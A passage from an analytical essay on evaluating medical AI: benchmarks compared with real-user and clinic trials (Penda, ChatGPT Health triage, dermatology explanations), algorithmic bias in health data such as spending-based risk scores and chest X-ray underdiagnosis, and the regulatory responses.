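This is a useful way to think about the problem, though the two halves are less separate than they look. The models in Bean and colleagues' experiment suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant, so users with no medical training had to pick from mostly wrong suggestions. Some of the last 30 points may therefore be due to the models' errors, which a benchmark that penalised wrong suggestions could detect. Raman and colleagues also describe the experiment as a clinical trial with real patients, but the participants were volunteers acting out a script, and someone with a real headache might behave quite differently.

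Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated users could replace real ones, with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. Exam scores didn't predict real users' results either. The models sometimes scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right.

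All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better ones would help real users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions. The tool understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill. The test involved no users, so developers can't blame all the failures on confused users. The result also supports using benchmarks, since a structured test on written cases was enough to find a dangerous fault.

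### Experts and beginners

Ghassemi's group has studied how the effect of AI depends on who is using it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; final version published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues showed photographs of skin to 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. The lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, while the doctors had the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph alone. Image models trained for the study supplied the diagnoses, and some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images.

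AI help raised the lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI's answer came with a written explanation, they gained 13.4 points if the AI was right and lost 21.1 if it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's answer, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6. Zewe quotes Ghassemi as saying that lay users improved because they relied on the model, and that the team had simply managed to train very good models for this task.

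The AI was right on ten of every twelve images, so the average gain from written explanations is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points, which matches what the researchers measured. If the two effects stayed the same size, the explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time. The model's accuracy, which a benchmark measures, therefore matters a great deal here. But the average counts every mistake equally, even though a patient who wrongly dismisses a melanoma loses far more than one who worries about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

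Wrong answers from the AI barely affected the doctors, and the authors credit their expertise. I suspect that part of the explanation is simpler.

Without help, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could change few correct answers to wrong ones. Medical students deferred to the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects people. The protection also weakened when the AI answered first. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

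### Trials in clinics

The strongest evidence for AI in live care comes from Penda. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. Independent doctors reviewed the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error per 14 visits. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of their visits that set off a serious warning fell from 45% to 35%.

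These are large effects for a model that was already behind the best available when the study came out. The study's weak point is that the reviewers judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. The team also had language models review the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about using one model to grade another. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

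Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used more than notes to assess a language model's advice. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving the advice. Doctors at the clinic then saw the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. According to Raman and colleagues' summary, the advice made health workers reconsider their tests and diagnoses, and the workers preferred the assisted notes, but they got no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

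A randomised trial has since measured outcomes for Penda's patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, a medical news site. The difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, describes the tool as safe and reports better clinical decisions.

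The trial leaves open whether the tool helps or harms patients. Only about 200 treatments failed in the whole trial. Assuming groups of equal size, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points either way, and more after allowing for patients who share a clinician. The result is compatible with anything from a fifth fewer failures to two fifths more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect within two weeks. Still, the trial gives no evidence that better notes lead to healthier patients.

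### What would settle the dispute

Zhang and colleagues disagree with defenders of benchmarks about whether benchmark scores predict results in prospective studies. Researchers could test this by recording the scores of many systems in advance, studying each system in real care with the same outcomes, and checking whether the systems with higher scores helped patients more.

Bean and colleagues' experiment is a small version of this, and its results count against benchmarks. But it compared only three models and had very few exam questions for some scenarios (six for tinnitus), so chance could have hidden a modest relationship. There are also few trials to add to it. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, Rudzicz (2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

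Regulators already accept some proxies that passed this sort of test. They approve drugs for lowering blood pressure without waiting for evidence that each one prevents strokes, because many earlier trials linked lower blood pressure to fewer strokes. If trials linked a benchmark to patient benefit in the same way, it would deserve similar trust, at least for systems like those in the trials. Without such trials, Zhang and colleagues' rule is safer.

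Their rule is hard to follow in practice because models change faster than trials finish. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o in mid-2025, but its results came out in June 2026, after OpenAI had released several better models. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily swap in another model. If it does, its managers will have to decide whether the trial's results still apply, and a benchmark may be the only quick evidence they have.

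One solution is to keep randomising with each new model, leaving half the clinicians on the old version for a few months while researchers follow patients in both groups. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take very roughly 150,000 patients. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so it could reach that number in about five months, though following up that many people would be expensive. Each update would also add another comparison between benchmark scores and patients' results.

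## Biased medical records and who should correct them

A tool can help patients on average in a trial and still fail some of them. Ghassemi and Mohamed trace many such failures to the medical records that models learn from. A record contains what doctors noticed, ordered and wrote down, so it preserves any worse treatment they gave some patients. A model trained on those decisions repeats them, and a hospital can use the model on far more patients than any one doctor sees. Ghassemi and Mohamed therefore refuse to treat gaps between groups as "biological fate".

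Their best-known historical example is the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran from 1932 to 1972. Its doctors withheld treatment from about 400 Black men in Alabama, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The study affects today's medical records through patients' distrust of doctors, although nobody builds hospital models from its data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, cited research that traces some Black patients' distrust of medicine to the exposure of the study. People who distrust doctors use less care, so their records show less care.

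Three months before the commentary, Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, had collected examples of bias from every stage of care. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, misread levels in patients with darker skin when oxygen is low, which is when doctors most need the reading. In a 1999 study, doctors recommended a heart procedure less often for Black patients than for white patients with statistically identical files. More data from Black patients would not fix a faulty device or a doctor's habit. Deleting sensitive details may not help either. One algorithm for predicting missed appointments stayed biased after its developers removed personal details, because it still used past absences, some of which were due to a lack of transport or childcare.

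### Spending in place of illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for a programme of extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. Health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical spending over the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

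Suppose two women both have diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease. One has paid sick leave and sees her specialists regularly, so her care costs $9,000 a year. The other loses wages whenever she goes to a clinic, so she goes less often and her care costs $7,200. If the programme takes everyone with predicted spending above $8,000, only the first woman will get a nurse, even if the model predicts both bills perfectly. The $1,800 difference is realistic, since care for Black patients in the study cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

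The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. To simulate a fairer cut-off, they replaced healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

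An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same medical costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues more generally that conventional validation would have accepted spending as a reliable measure, even though spending is an unfair substitute for need where access to care is unequal.

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

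| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, and found more of the illness. But it missed some expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money. The share was still well below the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used information about how ill people turned out to be, which isn't available when a prediction is made.

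The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with spending cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Pain that the grades missed

The commentary's more hopeful example is a 2021 study of knee arthritis, which Obermeyer also worked on. Radiologists grade knee damage on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British patients. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or isolation might make their pain worse, but the grades might also miss damage inside the knee.

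To find out, the researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict patients' reported pain, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients given the same grade by radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained about 9% of the gap. Among patients given the same score by the network, it was 6.1 points, so the scores explained 43%.

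Ghassemi and Mohamed incorrectly write that this work "closed disparities in pain scores". The network's score left more than half of the racial gap unexplained, and no patient received treatment because of the score, so it didn't relieve anyone's pain. The researchers estimated that using it in place of the grades could double the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%, but they called this analysis speculative.

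The commentary credits the result to data from underserved populations, which is only part of the explanation. A network trained without any Black patients still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much on average. Learning from patients' own reports seems to have helped even when the training data was not diverse.

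Any such result could reflect where an X-ray was taken rather than the knee itself, because clinics differ in their patients. Another network identified the clinic correctly for more than 95% of X-rays from the same collection. Dartmouth Health describes models that seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer but were using differences in equipment and site. The knee-pain team checked for this and found no sign that their network relied on one site or simply inferred a patient's race. They could not say which features of the knee it used.

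### Chest X-rays and the missing evidence

Ghassemi and Mohamed also name "performance differences in chest X-ray diagnostics" as a harm of medical machine learning. Their two references for this are Angela Saini's *Superior* and Harriet Washington's *Medical Apartheid*, books about race in science and medicine rather than imaging studies. Washington's came out in 2006, years before the models in question. The claim was sound, and Ghassemi had helped produce the evidence for it four months earlier, so the references may be a simple mistake.

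The missing study is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained models on three public collections, 707,626 images in all, and measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a model labels as healthy. In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These groups also had fewer false alarms, so the models were not simply making more errors of every kind for them.

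One collection showed the reverse for sex and age, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. It came from a research hospital that selects its patients, and the estimate for the oldest group used very few images. The labels are also a problem because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If radiologists missed more disease in Black patients, a model that made the same mistakes would be scored as correct, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

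The choice of measure can even reverse which group looks worse off. For example, a model might read the X-rays of 1,000 young people, 100 of them ill, and 1,000 old people, 600 of them ill. If it misses 30 ill people in the young group and 60 in the old group, and raises no false alarms, its underdiagnosis rate is 30% for the young and 10% for the old. But among the people it calls healthy, 3% of the young and 13% of the old are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data, so a developer who is free to choose the measure can pick the one that makes the model look better.

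The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

Developers can often close such gaps at the hospital that supplied the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. For some models, they used methods that give more weight to under-represented groups or remove demographic information. The best of these methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The team then tested the models on X-rays from other places, including Spain and Vietnam.

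Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. The researchers looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer, so developers could select models on that basis. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* reports that, for models that predict death, pooling hospitals by region made accuracy steadier when a model moved to another part of the United States but did not remove the gaps between groups.

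### Developers, hospitals or regulators

Developers can act fastest. The manufacturer in Obermeyer's study removed most of the measured bias by changing the label its algorithm was trained to predict, without changing how doctors behaved. Doctors already had a chance to correct the algorithm, since they decided whether to enrol many of the patients it flagged. The patients who joined were 19.2% Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among people with similar scores. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

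Medicine corrects itself slowly. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, an American Thoracic Society panel decided only in 2023 that doctors should stop using race to interpret lung tests. Borfitz (2026) notes in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* that reports of pulse oximeters working badly on darker skin go back to the 1970s.

However, a developer can switch to a better label only if one exists. Insurance and hospital records contain diagnoses as well as spending, but the usual label for a chest X-ray is a radiologist's opinion. Developers also have little reason to look for problems. This manufacturer acted after hearing from outside researchers, who had unusual access and helped fix the problem without pay.

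Ghassemi and Mohamed propose auditing clinicians. Suppose a model misses heart attacks more often in Black women than in other patients. The hospital would check whether its doctors do the same, for instance by counting the Black women they sent home who returned with a heart attack within days. If the doctors do, training them could help patients whom no model assesses, and whom neither a better label nor a rule about software can help.

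There is some evidence that care can change. Ghassemi and Nsoesie cite research in which women were more likely to die after a heart attack if a male doctor treated them, but the difference was smaller if he had more female colleagues or had treated more women. They also report that help with transport, housing or childcare cut missed appointments by an average of 9% across 12 clinics. However, they asked hospitals to audit algorithms, while the commentary extends the idea to auditing clinicians and names no hospital that has tried it.

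An audit also needs evidence that doesn't come from the doctors under review, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to them, such as a shortage of training images. It needs many patients too, since telling a 10% rate of missed diagnoses from a 20% rate takes roughly 200 ill patients in each group, more than most individual doctors will see. Ghassemi and Mohamed sensibly suggest auditing at the level of local or regional boards, where there are more patients and no single doctor is blamed for a chance result.

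The argument for regulators is that the other two may never act unless forced to. Borfitz reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which found that developers had tested only three on whether they improved patients' health. Developers bring more than 90% of AI devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Researchers traced one recent chain of such approvals to a product already on sale in 1976, when the modern system began. If regulators required reports of subgroup performance, buyers would at least see which patients a device fails.

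Such duties cost money and can delay useful tools. Leo Celi and his colleagues on the analysis proposed studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards, with subgroup analyses planned in advance. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a trial of 2,000 would include about 100 of them, enough to detect only a large difference. A small company might abandon its product, and a clinic without a radiologist would then lose a tool that could have helped the patients the rule was meant to protect.

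This objection is much stronger against compulsory trials than against disclosure. Developers already test their models, and splitting the results by group takes little extra work if the data records each patient's group. Disclosure is therefore the best place to start, because until someone measures a gap, developers can't repair it and hospitals can't investigate it. Yang and colleagues' results imply that each hospital should also repeat the test on its own patients.

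### What became of the requests

STANDING Together, an international project on health datasets, is the closest thing to the expert panels that the commentary asked for. It began in December 2021, before the commentary appeared, so it can't be a response. Ghassemi belonged to its working group of 23 experts. Mohamed did not co-author the final recommendations, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

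The project started with a review of existing standards and a survey of experts. Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023), in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, screened 10,646 records and found 30 relevant ones. The team then drafted 30 items and put them to a Delphi study, in which participants vote and comment in rounds while the organisers revise the text. The first round had 194 participants, the second had 106, and the third, which covered one late addition, had 71. The participants came from 25 countries, and about 16% were members of the public.

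The online rounds removed no items, because removing one required 75% of voters to want it out. Twenty-six people made the actual selection at a two-day meeting in Birmingham, where an item needed 70% support to stay. They dropped three items and added one, which left 29. The project reports input from 58 countries, but that figure counts people who looked at the drafts online.

Eighteen of the recommendations are for dataset creators, who should explain in plain language where the data came from, what patients were told about its use, which groups are missing and what biases are known. The other 11 are for data users, who should look for and reduce bias that could worsen health inequalities. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public met every quarter to shape the text, which gave patients a role they lacked in the panels the commentary proposed. The recommendations are voluntary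 unless a funder or regulator adopts them.

Regulators have only partly addressed the problem. In 2023 Arora and colleagues wrote that the FDA asked for demographic information where available but required no particular level of representation. In January 2025 the agency issued nonbinding draft guidance advising developers to report how their AI devices perform for different groups. Borfitz reported in September 2026 that the FDA's documents were still too vague for companies to proceed with confidence.

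FDA rules would probably not have covered the commentary's main example, because Obermeyer's algorithm allocated places in a care programme and did not diagnose anyone. Such uses are common. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said algorithms influence "almost every aspect of our business".

Two other US rules are broader. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule against discrimination in health care has required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. From January 2025, a separate transparency rule required makers of certified health-record software to disclose how developers had tested the fairness of predictive tools supplied with the software. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing that requirement.

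The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to examine their training data for bias. The law set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028.

### Measuring whether the rules work

Companies can comply with a disclosure rule without improving any patient's care. Celi told Borfitz that much current reporting is "performative" and that people will find ways around a checklist. We would therefore learn little about harm by counting the reports developers file.

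A regulator could learn more by introducing a rule in stages, with a randomly chosen half of the participating hospitals receiving and acting on subgroup results a year before the others. Researchers would then compare how often illnesses went undetected in each patient group at the two sets of hospitals, using later diagnoses by doctors who had not seen the model's first answer. The rule would be working if the worst-served patients had fewer missed illnesses. A narrower gap between patient groups would not be enough, since a hospital can also narrow it by missing more disease in everyone else. The researchers should also record which tools arrived late or not at all because of the rule, and estimate how many illnesses those tools would have caught.
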